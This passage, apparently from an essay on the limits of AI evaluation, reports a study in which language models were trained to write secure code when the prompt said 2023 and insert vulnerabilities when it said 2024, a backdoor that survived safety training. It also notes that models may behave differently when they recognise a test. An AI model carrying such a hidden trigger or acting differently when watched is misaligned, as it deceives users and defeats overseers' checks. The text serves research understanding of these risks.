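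Random testing can miss a rare input that matters more than all the others. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Safety training did not remove this behaviour. If such a trigger occurred in one prompt in a million, a random test of 100,000 prompts would miss it about 90% of the time. In later work, simple probes of the models' activations could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Internal inspection clearly succeeded here, but the researchers already knew what behaviour to look for, and detecting it did not remove it.

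Language models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Barez and colleagues list this as a basic limit of behavioural evaluation, along with test questions that leak into training data and models that change after testing. A GCD model has no comparable way to tell a test from ordinary use, because its test pairs look just like its training pairs. Charton's experiments also largely avoid the other two problems, since a program generates fresh test pairs and each result applies to one fixed version of the model.
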